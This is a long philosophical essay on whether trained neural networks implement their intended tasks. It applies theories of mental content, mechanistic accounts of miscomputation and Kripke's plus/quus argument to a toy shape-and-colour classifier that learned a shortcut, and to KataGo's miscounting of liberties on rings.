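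The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts Fodor's own answer, the asymmetric dependence theory, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990. Suppose that cats cause a state, and so do some dogs on dark nights. On this theory, the state represents *cat* if dogs cause it only because cats do, while cats would still cause it if dogs did not.

We can test this on the network by setting one weight to zero at a time. If a positive score represents *square*, a red circle should be able to cause one only because squares can. But with the shape weight at zero, a red circle still scores 4k, so the score does not represent *square*. *Red* does better on the four bright pictures, where only red things cause a positive score, but it fails once we add pale colours. A pale green square scores 0.2k, and with the colour weight at zero it scores k, so it can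 cause a positive score whether or not red things can. The theory therefore selects neither *square* nor *red*. At best the score represents something like "enough red and square combined", and on that reading every answer is correct.

Selected-function theories, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in different forms, hold that a state's content depends on what it, or the mechanism that produces or uses it, was selected for, by evolution or by learning. This allows for error, because something can have a function and fail to perform it. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* gives Neander's formula for simple perceptual states: a state represents a feature exactly when its function is to be caused by that feature. On a rival version, its function is to covary with the feature.

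The two versions give different results for the small network. In training, a positive score covaried perfectly with both squares and red things, so the covariation version doesn't settle which one the score represents. Neander's version depends on causes, and colour contributed four-fifths of the score. Gradient descent strengthened both connections because both lowered the loss, but it strengthened colour's more. On Neander's version, the content is therefore mostly *red*, and a positive score for the red circle is not an error.

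Millikan's theory gives more weight to how later processes use a state and what had to be true for that use to succeed. In training, success meant matching the label, and the network's makers labeled a picture "+1" because it showed a square. If their reasons are part of what explains that success, the score represents *square* and the network misrepresents the red circle as a square. If only the stored labels count, redness explains the success equally well.

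KataGo may be an easier case for Millikan's theory. If David Wu's conjecture is right, a state in the network counts a group's liberties correctly for an open chain but overcounts them for a ring. The state could represent the number of liberties, in which case it is wrong about the ring, or the total that has arrived from neighbouring stones, in which case it is right about both. The two numbers nearly always agreed in training, where large rings were rare. But only liberties affect capture under the rules of Go, so the arriving total helped to predict the winner only because it usually equalled the number of liberties. This is a reason to call the count for the ring a misrepresentation, and it doesn't depend on anyone's reasons for labelling a picture.

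Philosophers have long disagreed about such verdicts. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* offers a solution for the frog, but reports that the many earlier attempts are generally considered unconvincing. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan wrote that no existing naturalistic theory picks out content as specific as we normally assume thoughts to have. The post itself is more optimistic, and credits Dretske, Millikan and Fodor with important progress. Nobody can observe the evolution of frogs, so some of the disagreement about them could come from missing evidence. Missing evidence can't explain the disagreement about the small network, because we know every training picture, every label and every change to the weights.

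### Testing for representation

A more practical approach begins with conditions that many theories share. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property while a system performs a task:

1. Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
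3. Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding turns these conditions into experiments. To test for information, researchers train a probe to predict the property Z from the internal state h. If it succeeds on new examples, the mutual information

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

must be fairly high. Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the state. To test for use, researchers alter the state so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, while changing as little else as possible. If the system then does worse at the task, it was using the information.

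The second test is needed because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise treats as separate questions whether a feature can be read from a network's state and whether the rest of the network uses it. When BERT had trouble with swapped subjects and objects, it seems to have contained the relevant information without using it.

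In the shape-and-colour network, the states to test are the two parts of the score, ks for shape and 4kc for colour. On the training pictures, the *colour* part meets all three conditions for representing *shape*. It carries all the information there is about shape, which is one bit if squares and circles are equally common. The network uses this information, since deleting the colour part after two steps of training lowers the probability of the right answer from about 95% to 64%. The colour part can also be wrong about shape. If an experimenter copies its value from the green circle into the run on the red square, the network answers "circle". But the colour part also meets the same conditions for representing colour. The conditions don't rule out either property, because shape and colour always vary together in the training pictures.

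With all four pictures, each part gives information only about its own property. Whether the network uses this information then depends on how we mark its answers.

| Part deleted | Right answers if we mark by shape | Right answers if we mark by colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Shape part | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Colour part | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

If the task is to report colour, the network uses the colour part, because deleting it halves the number of right answers. If the task is to report shape, deleting the colour part makes every answer right, so the colour information was only causing errors. Deleting the shape part changes the output scores but none of the answers.

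The test for use therefore requires someone to specify the task first. Harding does this deliberately, to study representation without first settling how a network's states come to be about the world. That is reasonable for explaining how a network performs a known task, but here the task itself is in question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to the same requirement for a different reason, which is that tying representation to one task makes claims about it less general. The paper also drops the third condition.

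Harding notes that misrepresentation can happen when part of a network malfunctions, or when the inputs change so that a once reliable state becomes misleading. The red circle is an example of the second, and theorists like Neander usually deny that such cases are misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues identify a related difficulty. "Read the colour and report it" describes the network's answers to the four pictures exactly, so it leaves no errors for a misrepresentation to explain. We can say that the network misrepresents shape only if we prefer a description that fits its answers less well.

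They suggest two possible reasons for such a preference. The less accurate algorithm may be simpler, or a larger system may treat the network's answer as an error and push it towards that algorithm. Simplicity doesn't favour shape over colour. The second reason would apply if the makers kept training the network with red circles labelled as circles, but not if they stopped training before anyone noticed the problem.

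### Content that ignores the surroundings

On all these theories, content depends on the relation between the network and the things in its pictures. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, argues that computational theories mainly use another kind of content, which is mathematical. Egan's example is a filter in David Marr's 1982 theory of vision that calculates how brightness changes across an image. In normal surroundings, sharp changes often mark the edges of objects. But the filter would compute the same mathematical function even if light behaved so differently that the filter's output had nothing to do with edges.

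Egan distinguishes the *mathematical content* of the filter's states, which is the numbers they stand for, from *cognitive content*, such as *edge*. A mathematical description shows what very different systems have in common. For example, a brain working out how to move a hand to an object may subtract one position from another, as a sailor does when plotting a course.

The mathematical content of the shape-and-colour network is the weighted sum k(s + 4c) and its sign. This content is the same whether the pictures come from a factory that paints every square red or from a toy box with every combination of shape and colour. It is also the same whether the makers wanted to detect squares or red things, so it doesn't determine which of the two tasks the network implements. Egan need not regard this as a fault, since such choices belong instead to cognitive content, which connects the mathematics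 with the ability that a theorist wants to explain. But in Egan's examples the theorist assumes from the start that the system succeeds and asks how, and nobody can assume this about a network that may be using a shortcut.

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir replies that even mathematical content can depend on more specific content. A gate in a robot arm might have a high output if either input is high, and a low output only if both are low. If high voltages represent pressure on the left or right side of the gripper, the gate computes OR. If low voltages represent pressure, a low output means pressure on both sides, so the same gate computes AND. This is a real difficulty for Egan's claim that non-mathematical content plays no part in identifying a computation. It makes little difference to the small network, because Egan and Shagrir can agree on the arithmetic and still not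 know whether a positive score represents *square* or *red*.

### Does the account only move the question?

An obvious objection to the semantic account is that it replaces the question of which task the network performs with the question of what its states represent, which is also unanswered. The same choice between shape and colour arises again, and theories of content either disagree about it or don't settle it.

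Semantic accounts also risk circularity. Geiger and colleagues hold that the content of an inner state depends at least largely on its role in the algorithm the system implements. If content also determines which algorithm the system implements, neither can be used to determine the other. Shagrir accepts that a computational explanation of the mind in purely natural terms must also explain content in those terms, but does not try to do so. Selected-function theories may have a similar gap. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that they explain the content of states in a system already organised to use them, and so can't explain how a system first comes to represent anything.

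The best reply comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose theory treats content as a combination of facts that we can investigate separately. On his account, a system's internal states represent the world when they interact in internal processes and have relations to the world that the system can use, such as correlation, and when both the processes and the relations serve some task or function. Natural selection and learning explain why such systems exist. The claim that a state represents shape is then a claim about what the state correlates with, how later steps use it and what feedback shaped it. Mapping accounts and causal abstraction leave out the feedback.

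Training feedback can affect what a network represents even when it does not change the network's answers. Suppose one training picture in ten is mismatched and labelled by its shape, and training stops while the network still answers by colour. Every answer by colour on a mismatched picture has raised the loss, so matching the shape explains success in training better than matching the colour does. On Shea's approach, this is a good reason to say that the network misrepresents a red circle. The ordinary Waterbirds network is such a case, because its training set included some mismatched pictures. In the version with no mismatched pictures, feedback never favoured the bird over the background, and the reply does not clearly settle what the network represents. The semantic account therefore helps only when the training data sometimes break the correlation.

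The reliance on history has the odd consequence that two networks with identical weights can differ in what their states represent. If someone happened to type the trained weights into a new network by chance, it would give the same answers as the trained one, but its states would have no history of feedback. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the philosophers' version of this case, in which an imaginary being called Swampman has the right internal organisation but no past. Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first and would acquire it through learning from success and failure. A network with frozen weights could not acquire content this way. The consequence is easier to accept for a claim about what a network is getting right or wrong than for a claim about which procedure it carries out, since the two networks do the same arithmetic.

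### Content in large trained networks

Language models raise the question on a larger scale, because many of them learn only from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model's internal states could be about the world, rather than merely open to interpretation by people. They think this requires causal links to the world and a suitable history of learning or selection. They don't think it is enough for the states to mirror the structure of something in the world, as a model's colour words may mirror the arrangement of the colours. Such correspondences are too easy to find, as were the mappings in Putnam's rock example.

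They argue that human writers can supply the causal links. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it because they learned the word from others, and a language model could be another link in that chain. The requirement about history is harder to meet, since training to predict the next word gives a model's states a function that concerns only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a function that concerns the world in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training favours the kinds of answer they prefer. If people rank answers partly by truthfulness, they argue, the model acquires the function of producing true statements. A false statement is then a failure of that function, even if the model makes many of them.

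The training signal comes from a second model that predicts how people would rank an answer. True answers and answers that people would rank highly are mostly the same, but they differ when the raters are mistaken, so the training may have selected for either one. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a good case that the states of a model trained this way can be about uranium rather than just about the word "uranium". Their argument doesn't show that the model's function is to be right about uranium rather than to satisfy the raters, so the disjunction problem remains.

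Researchers can also credit a network with too much content. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that a network's inputs and outputs represent things, because people interpret them that way, but finds no general justification for treating its inner units and weights as representing individual features of the world. Later studies that changed inner states and predicted the effects have strengthened the case that inner states represent some particular variables, but they don't support assigning a meaning to every part of a network.

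Boge, cautious for a different reason, denies that present networks have concepts even by a fairly modest standard. By one such standard, an animal has the concept of a colour only if it can also represent a contrasting colour and at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as shapes, and can combine them. Alex, a parrot, came close to showing this by answering questions about whether objects, including ones it had never seen, were the same or different in colour, shape or other respects. The shape-and-colour network has a separate input for each property, but it gives only one answer and can't be asked about colour and shape in turn.

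Boge says that networks instead have "functional concept proxies", inner structures that function like a concept in many situations but fail in ways that a real concept would not. A positive score is such a proxy for *square* as long as every square is red and every circle green, but it fails on the red circle. We can use the term to describe both the success and the failure without deciding whether the score represented *square* or *red*.

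## Mechanistic accounts: what the network is for

If a damaged calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, we need to know only what calculators are for to say it has made a mistake. We don't need a theory of what its states represent. The mechanistic account of computation, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has developed since 2007, includes such a purpose in the definition of a computing system. If a trained network is for reporting shapes, its wrong answer to a green square is an error and not just an answer to some other question. But nobody chose the network's weights by hand, so what gives the network its purpose is less clear than with a calculator.

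### Machines that can get their own computation wrong

A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose joint activity explains what the whole does, as the heart, blood and vessels explain circulation. Coelho Mollo, in *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, lists four conditions for physical computation that most versions of the account share. Put simply, they are:

1. The system changes physical variables according to a rule that depends only on how the variables can differ, not on what they are made of.
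2. The variables are parts of a mechanism that has a purpose.
3. The changes happen inside that mechanism.
4. Making such changes by the rule is one of the things the mechanism is for.

Philosophers call a process that meets the first condition *medium-independent*. Removing a cork from a bottle, an example from Tucker's *How to Explain Miscomputation* (2018), is not medium-independent, because every method requires a cork and a bottle. Addition qualifies because a machine can add with voltages or with gears. A network's arithmetic also qualifies, since the same weights can run on different kinds of chip.

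The fourth condition allows for mistakes. Suppose a computer that should compute a function f malfunctions on the input i and outputs something other than f(i). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two descriptions of this case. On a causal account, the computer computed some other function g, because it went through a process that fits g. On the mechanistic account, it failed to compute f correctly, which is a *miscomputation*.

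Piccinini (2015), in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, gives the example of Intel's Pentium processor, which Intel had to recall because a bug made it miscalculate. An account on which the chip correctly computed something else would not explain the recall. Piccinini also separates miscomputation from misrepresentation. A shop's till that correctly adds up the wrong prices shows a false total but does not miscompute. If it makes two mistakes in adding up the right prices and they cancel out, it miscomputes but still shows the true total.

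On the counterfactual account, the shape-and-colour network computes colour, and "circle" is simply its output for a green square. On the mechanistic account, we can also say that the network should have answered "square", provided that its function is to report shape.

### Intention, use and causal role

The most obvious source of a function is what the makers intended. Wiggershaus's *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation* describes an approach to ordinary software in which the programmers' specification sets the criteria for correctness and malfunction. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) argues that a trained model has no such specification of its own, because its behavior comes from running a training procedure on examples. Its makers still had a purpose, but it may have been vague. People who collect photographs to train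 a cow detector may never have decided whether it should respond to a statue of a cow.

According to Tucker, Piccinini holds that designers or users can give a system the function of computing something only if the system, or at least properly working members of its kind, can compute it. Nobody can give a rock the function of running Minecraft just by wanting it to.

The colour-reading network cannot report the shape in all four pictures, so whether reporting shape is its function depends on which kind of network it belongs to. If the kind includes every network with the same two inputs and one neuron, some members can report the shape, such as one with the weights (2.5, 0). If the kind includes only networks with the same weights, no member can, so the network's answer to a green square is not a miscomputation. The Pentium bug supports using the wider kind. It was a design flaw shared by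 other chips made to that design, and Piccinini still counts their wrong results as miscomputations.

Even the wider kind may not help with KataGo. If its function is to play only moves that never throw away a win, then some setting of its weights must make it do so, and nobody knows whether one exists. A more modest function, such as playing better than people do, is clearly achievable. But a program can perform that function well and still lose some games, so the function alone does not make each losing move an error.

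A network's function may also come from its use. In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini (2024) hold that an artifact's function is what it regularly contributes to its users' goals, however it came to do so. Piccinini explains in a comment on the post *Does Computation Require Representation?* that such functions depend on a thing's current causal powers. On this view, if someone accidentally typed a useful network's weights into a computer, the copy would have a function as soon as people regularly benefited from it, even though no one had designed or trained it.

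According to Dong and Piccinini, a part's function is what it does on the occasions when it contributes. A function that depends on present contributions can therefore survive when many of them stop. If most people's lungs failed in a pneumonia pandemic, for example, lungs would still be for supplying oxygen. Similarly, suppose someone uses the colour-reading network to sort shapes in a factory where every square is red, then moves it to a toy box with every combination of shape and colour. Half its answers are now wrong, but when it helps, it still helps by giving the right shape.

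In the comments on their post, Fabian Hundertmark objects that this reply may attribute functions to parts that could never perform them. If it were enough that an activity *would* help, a womb would have the function of releasing eggs. This objection doesn't apply to the network, because it does report the right shape for red squares and green circles. But the network also helps a person who wants to find red things, and for that person its function is to report colour. Tucker allows that the same device can miscompute by one person's standard but not by another's.

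A part's causal role, meaning what it currently contributes to the behaviour of the whole, is a poor source of standards for what the part should do. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, points out that pigment plays a causal role in making some eyes green, although green eyes have no purpose. In the network, the colour part decides every answer on the four bright pictures. This correctly describes how the network works, but any broken machine can be described just as correctly, so causal role alone can't make an answer wrong.

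### Selection for and selection of

According to selected-effects theories, which also underlie some theories of mental content, a part's function is the effect it was selected for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive. Training is also a kind of selection, since it keeps changes that lower the loss. It might therefore give the network a function without anyone having to ask what the makers wanted.

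In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that shows what this idea requires. Balls of several sizes sit above a series of shelves with holes that get smaller from one shelf to the next. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. All the smallest balls are green, and none of the others are, but the balls fall through because of their size. A small ball painted red would still reach the bottom, and a large ball painted green would not. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls and selection *for* smallness.

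Shape and colour are perfectly correlated in the training pictures, as smallness and green are in the toy. But colour doesn't help a ball through a hole, whereas shape and colour both help to lower the network's loss. This difference is a reason to doubt that training, like the toy, selects for only one of the two properties while the other merely comes along.

The loss on each training picture is about 0.69 when both weights are zero. The gradient points along (1, 2), so the first step raises the shape weight by 0.5 and the colour weight by 1. Changing only the shape weight would lower the loss to 0.47, and changing only the colour weight would lower it to 0.13. Changing both lowers it to 0.08. Gradient descent makes each change because it lowers the loss, so it selects for using shape and for using colour, with more weight on colour. For a very small step, colour accounts for four-fifths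 of the fall in the loss.

Training can also select features of the network without selecting for them. Suppose all the squares are wooden and all the circles are plastic, but the network receives only shape and colour. Training then produces a network that answers +1 for wooden things. Wood is analogous to green in Sober's toy because the material never affects an input.

The colour weight grew because colour and label agreed, and that agreement depended on both shape and colour. If a red training square had been a red circle, its label would have been −1, and it would have pushed the colour weight down instead of up. Painting the square green would also have reversed the push, so shape does not get a special role just because the makers used it to assign the labels. It may be most accurate to say that training selected for matching the labels. This does not settle which task it selected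 for, because both tasks match every label and the training set contains no label for a green square.

The result changes if one training picture in ten has a colour and shape that don't match, and a label that follows the shape. With the same starting weights and step size, the first three steps raise the colour weight, and the fourth begins to lower it. The network still classifies by colour until the ninth step. If its makers stopped training after the fifth step, the network would classify by colour even though training had already begun to select against doing so. Misclassifying a green square would then be a failure by the standard of the network's own training as well as by its makers' standard.

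Without mismatched pictures, selection can set the wrong standard. Training changed the network that started from the weights (6, −3) exactly as it changed the one that started from zero, but after 1,000 steps the first answers by shape and the second by colour. If a network's function is what the changes in training favoured, and they favoured colour more, then the shape-reading network departs from its function when it correctly identifies a green square. It gets the square right because of its starting weights, which training did not select. This is a strong reason not to define the intended task by selection alone.

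Knowing what training selected for still helps explain how a network works. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who finds a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat and models it as a radiator. The bulb has a thin wire inside a glass tube because its designers made it to give light, which the radiator model leaves out. Someone who modelled the colour-reading network as a shape detector would likewise have trouble explaining why its colour weight is twice its shape weight.

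### When every part works

In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. Buda and colleagues describe an error of functioning as a failure in the physical execution of a program, and an error of conclusion as a failure in its design. Turing's own idea of an error of conclusion was broader. Such errors become possible once people attach meaning to a machine's output, and Turing expected any machine that reasons by induction to make some.

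In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) argue that "malfunction", as philosophers of artifacts normally use the word, covers only one type of computational error. Tucker adds that some malfunctions are not miscomputations, because a system has to compute to miscompute.

| What went wrong | Example | What the system computes |
|---|---|---|
| A broken part changes how outputs depend on inputs | A damaged circuit gives 9 volts where it should give a low voltage | A function it should not compute |
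| A broken part makes the inputs irrelevant | A circuit's output is stuck at 2 volts | Nothing |
| The parts work as designed, but the design is flawed | The Pentium bug | A function its designers did not want |
| Training works as designed, but the examples do not suit the task | The colour-reading network | Colour instead of shape, on the four pictures |

In the last case, the chip multiplies and adds correctly, and gradient descent lowers the loss as it should. Buda and colleagues propose judging a larger system that includes the training examples, the training procedure and the resulting model. They count gaps in the examples as errors of design. On this view, the fault in the small network lies in the missing green squares, and the fault in the COVID-19 networks lies in taking X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different sources.

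With KataGo, at least part of the fault lies in how the developers set up self-play, which produced too few games with large rings.

Some mechanists would not call any of this miscomputation. They argue that a machine that physically works as it should can't miscompute just because its designer or programmer made a mistake. Buda and colleagues report a similar conclusion about software, that a copy of a program can't malfunction because every failure comes either from the hardware or from the design that all the copies share. Copies of KataGo fit this description, since they all have the same weights and misjudge the same rings. The two sides disagree about what to call the failure and whom to hold responsible for it, but both accept that what the network computes differs from what its makers wanted.

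A part inside KataGo might still fail at its own function. If David Wu is right that the network overcounts the liberties of rings, training probably favoured the part that does the counting because correct counts helped to predict the winner. Counting liberties would then be that part's function, and it would fail at this on a ring even though it works the same way there as on an open chain.

Whether this is a malfunction depends on which conditions are appropriate, because Dong and Piccinini identify a part's function by what it does in appropriate conditions. Positions with rings qualify if the rules of Go set the standard, but perhaps not if the positions common in training do. The rules are the better standard for a program that has to play any opponent.

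Buda and colleagues also recognise *errors of justification*, in which a system gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Their example is a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. By this standard, the colour-reading network makes an error even on a red square. This counts as an error on the mechanistic account only if the network's function includes a procedure, such as answering on the basis of shape, as well as the right outputs. Makers who specified only the outputs they wanted have not settled whether it does.

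### A purpose does not show that the network performs the task

The makers of the two networks with different starting weights wanted both to identify the shape, but only one outputs the correct shape for all four pictures. They had the same intention before training, when the network with zero weights gave every picture a score of zero. Their intention is a reason to mark "circle" as the wrong answer for a green square, but it is not evidence of what the network would output.

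The mechanistic account therefore also needs a way to determine what a system computes when it malfunctions. Tucker argues that Piccinini never explicitly provides one, and considers the suggestion that we label a faulty device's states as we would a working one's. Suppose a working circuit treats voltages up to 3 as 0 and voltages above 5 as 1, and is supposed to output 0 when both inputs are 1. Given two inputs of 6 volts, it outputs 3 volts, as it should. A faulty circuit also outputs 3 volts for these inputs, but it treats all voltages up to 6 alike.

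If we use the working circuit's labels, the faulty one has turned two 1s into a 0, which is the correct output. Yet it can't distinguish 6 volts from 3. Tucker concludes that we should label a device's states by the distinctions the device itself makes, so the faulty circuit has turned two 0s into a 0.

The faulty circuit behaves much like a network with a shortcut, since it gives the right output without making the distinction the task requires. Similarly, if we applied the labels of a proper shape detector to the colour-reading network, we would say it recognises a square whenever it is shown a red one, even though it would give the same answer for a red circle.

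Tucker holds that what a system computes depends only on the system, while what it *should* compute depends on things outside it, such as a designer's goals or an evolutionary history. The system miscomputes when the two differ. One drawback of this view is that even the solar system may compute something, since a system can compute without having the function of computing. For readers who find this unacceptable, Tucker offers a compromise: a system must have the function of computing to compute at all, but its function never determines *which* computation it performs.

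This compromise may also answer a dilemma that *The Challenge of Miscomputation* (Fresco and Shagrir, 2026) poses for accounts that rely on norms. If the norm is to compute one specific function, a system that departs from that function breaks the norm and so doesn't compute at all. If the norm is only to compute some function or other, any system that computes meets it, and so never miscomputes. A mechanist can reply that the general norm makes the colour-reading network a computing system, while the specific one makes its answer to a green square wrong.

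The reply seems sound, but it limits what the mechanistic account contributes here. The network's causal structure determines that it answers by colour, as on the counterfactual account. Appealing to the network's function adds only that it should have answered by shape.

### Objections to the account

Maley objects to requiring medium-independence. A lawn sprinkler follows a rule in Piccinini's broad sense, because water pressure and nozzle position determine where the water goes and how fast. Maley argues that if medium-independence only means ignoring some physical properties, too many things will count as computers. A stricter reading would exclude the brain, unless we assumed from the start that the brain computes. Designers of machines can stipulate that a certain range of voltages counts as 1, but nobody has done this for neurons.

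A mechanist can answer part of Maley's objection by pointing out that a sprinkler is for watering lawns, which it can't do with voltages. The brain is a harder case. Trained networks largely avoid the problem because engineers specify their arithmetic in terms of numbers and build chips to carry it out. Training leaves open which task the arithmetic performs, but Maley's objection does not concern that question.

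Another objection is that purposes are not objective. Joe Dewhurst defends a perspectival view, on which a mechanism has the function of computing only relative to an explanation someone wants to give. Coelho Mollo replies by distinguishing thin perspectives, which anyone can adopt at will, from thick ones, which depend on the shared methods and aims of a scientific field. If thin perspectives were enough, every system would correctly compute one function and miscompute indefinitely many others. Anyone could then make the colour-reading network's mistakes count as successes by deciding to be interested in colour.

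Coelho Mollo also argues that functions which come from designers or users are objective in one sense, since what those people intended is a matter of fact. The two sides are therefore closer on trained networks than they first appear. On both views, people's aims set the standard, and an observer can't change what the makers wanted after seeing the network's answers. The two sides differ more about brains, which have no makers.

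Shagrir's three-voltage device raises a further problem, because it can serve as an AND gate or an OR gate and its own workings do not show which it is. A recent mechanistic proposal is to identify the gate by the device's more distant effects, without appealing to what its states represent. For example, a plankton with two light sensors might work in a similar way, swimming up if both receive bright light, drifting if both are dark, and otherwise moving sideways. If swimming up matters because it leads to food, the system computes AND, because only bright light in both sensors makes the plankton swim up. If moving matters because leaving a crowd reduces competition, the system computes OR, because any light makes the plankton move.

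This idea can give a network a purpose even if its makers never wrote one down. Suppose the colour-reading network controls a robot arm that puts blocks through square and round holes. Only a block's shape affects whether it fits, so the network's function is to report shape. The plankton's system supports both AND and OR for every combination of light, whereas the network's answers fit both shape and colour only for red squares and green circles. When a green square jams in the round hole, the arm's purpose explains why the network's answer was wrong, but it doesn't change the fact that the network reports colour.

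## An error at the intended task, or success at a different one?

When the colour-reading network outputs "circle" for a green square, we can describe it as reporting shape and making an error, or as reporting colour correctly. The same choice comes up for nearly every trained network, because hardly any match their intended task on every input. If implementing a task required an exact match, almost no image classifier would implement its task. By that standard, people couldn't add either, since everyone sometimes gets a sum wrong.

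### Agreement depends on the mix of inputs

One remedy is to say that a network approximately implements a task if its answers differ from the task's on at most a small share of inputs. The share on which they differ depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose all the pictures are bright, and shape and colour conflict in a fraction p of them. The shape-and-colour network then agrees with the shape task on 1 − p of the pictures and with the colour task on all of them.

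The network answers by shape when the colours are pale enough, so it doesn't fit the colour task perfectly either. If r is the share of the mismatched pictures that are this pale, the network gives the wrong answer for the shape task on p(1 − r) of all pictures and for the colour task on pr of them.

| Mismatched pictures (p) | Pale share of these (r) | Agreement with shape | Agreement with colour |
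|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 20% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 80% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 60% |

Changing p moves both scores but never reverses their order. The network agrees with both tasks on every matched picture, so only the mismatched pictures can make the scores differ, and the shape score is higher exactly when r is more than a half. Adding ten thousand red squares to the test would push both scores towards 100% without giving any reason to prefer one task. A high score therefore can't show that a network does the intended task with a few errors, since the network may score just as high on a different task.

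Causal abstraction has an approximate version too, as Geiger and colleagues note, and its score also depends on the choice of interventions. Suppose we swap the network's shape part between the two training pictures to test whether that part determines the network's answer. The score is 50% if we include swaps of a picture with itself, which change nothing, and 0% if we leave them out.

### Plus and quus

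The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book about an argument that Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definitions. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person has done only finitely many additions. Suppose that all of them used numbers below 57.
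2. Let "quus" be the function that gives x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every answer the person has given fits quus as well as plus.
3. If the person meant plus by "+", some fact about them makes it true that they meant plus and not quus.
4. This fact must determine the right answer for every pair of numbers, including untried ones. It must also show why the person *should* answer 125, and not 5, when someone asks for 68 + 57.
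5. No fact about the person does both.
6. So there is no fact about which function the person meant.

Kripke's imaginary sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind, so the argument doesn't depend on missing evidence. The fifth premise needs the most defence, and Kripke defends it by going through the facts that might settle what the person meant. For example, if the person learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, the same doubt arises about what they meant by "count", because they have only ever counted small heaps. Kripke called it "insane and intolerable" to conclude that nobody means anything, and went on to look for a way to live with the argument.

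The first two premises describe the position of anyone who has only a network's training record. The small sums are like the red squares and green circles, and 68 + 57 is like the green square.

### Dispositions include mistakes

A natural reply to the fifth premise appeals to dispositions. A person who means plus would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57, whether or not anyone ever asks. This is the counterfactual account of implementation applied to people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes three problems with it.

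People's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, and we can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even if it could never get there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without changing, whereas the person would need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that, the person could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say they now have the potential to become world champion.

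Dispositions also include mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith adds badly. But if Smith's dispositions determine what he means by "+", then he means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. The last problem is that a disposition is about what someone *would* answer, while the fourth premise is about what they *should* answer.

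Counting only dispositions under good conditions may help. In 2020 Jared Warren proposed that a person means plus if, in normal situations, the share of their answers that differ from the sum shrinks towards zero as they answer more questions. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink or exhaustion disturbs their thinking. This deals well with occasional slips, but not with Smith, who forgets to carry even when sober and rested. Critics also object that a person who meant some other function could still be disposed to answer with the sum, so Warren has to assume that the sum is the right answer for what the person means.

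### What carries over to machines and networks

In a 1984 lecture, Kripke applied the argument to computers. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains it with "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous limit and 0 otherwise. Every real calculator eventually breaks down, so its outputs never settle whether it multiplies or nultiplies. We can't settle it by saying that the calculator would give the product if it didn't malfunction, because its physical properties alone don't determine what counts as a malfunction. A calculator that malfunctions as an implementation of one program may be working perfectly as an implementation of another. The designers' intentions normally determine which program it is meant to implement, but a calculator that fell from the sky would have no designers.

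Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that the usual definition of computing a function survives Kripke's objections without becoming circular.

The problem of finite dispositions mostly disappears for a trained network. A digital network with inputs of a fixed size has only finitely many possible inputs, and its weights determine an output for each. If a network had learned to add from sums below 57, we could give it 68 and 57 and read the answer. Nobody could list the outputs of KataGo's network for every board, but each output is as definite as the ones people have seen. If a chip fails during a run, engineers can repeat the run on another chip.

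The problem of mistakes remains in full. Suppose the network outputs 5. We now know which function it computes on this input, but we can still disagree about whether it failed to compute plus or succeeded in computing quus. Running it on every other input would not settle this, because we could ask the same question about each further output. The third problem also remains, because the weights contain no information about which answers the makers wanted.

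### An ideal algorithm and one that matches every error

Geiger and colleagues discuss this choice for networks that nearly implement an algorithm. In their example, the task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. The ideal algorithm, M, checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the results. Suppose a network behaves as M predicts, except that one pair of different objects puts it in the state it normally has for a matching pair, and it then gives the wrong answer. Another algorithm, M\*, is the same as M except that it counts this pair as a match. Strictly speaking, the network implements M\* rather than M.

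It still seems natural to say that the network mistook the two objects for the same, which makes sense only if M is in some way the better description. Geiger and colleagues tentatively give two reasons for such a preference, simplicity and correction by a larger system, and both would favour M here. They add that generally choosing simpler algorithms may give better predictions.

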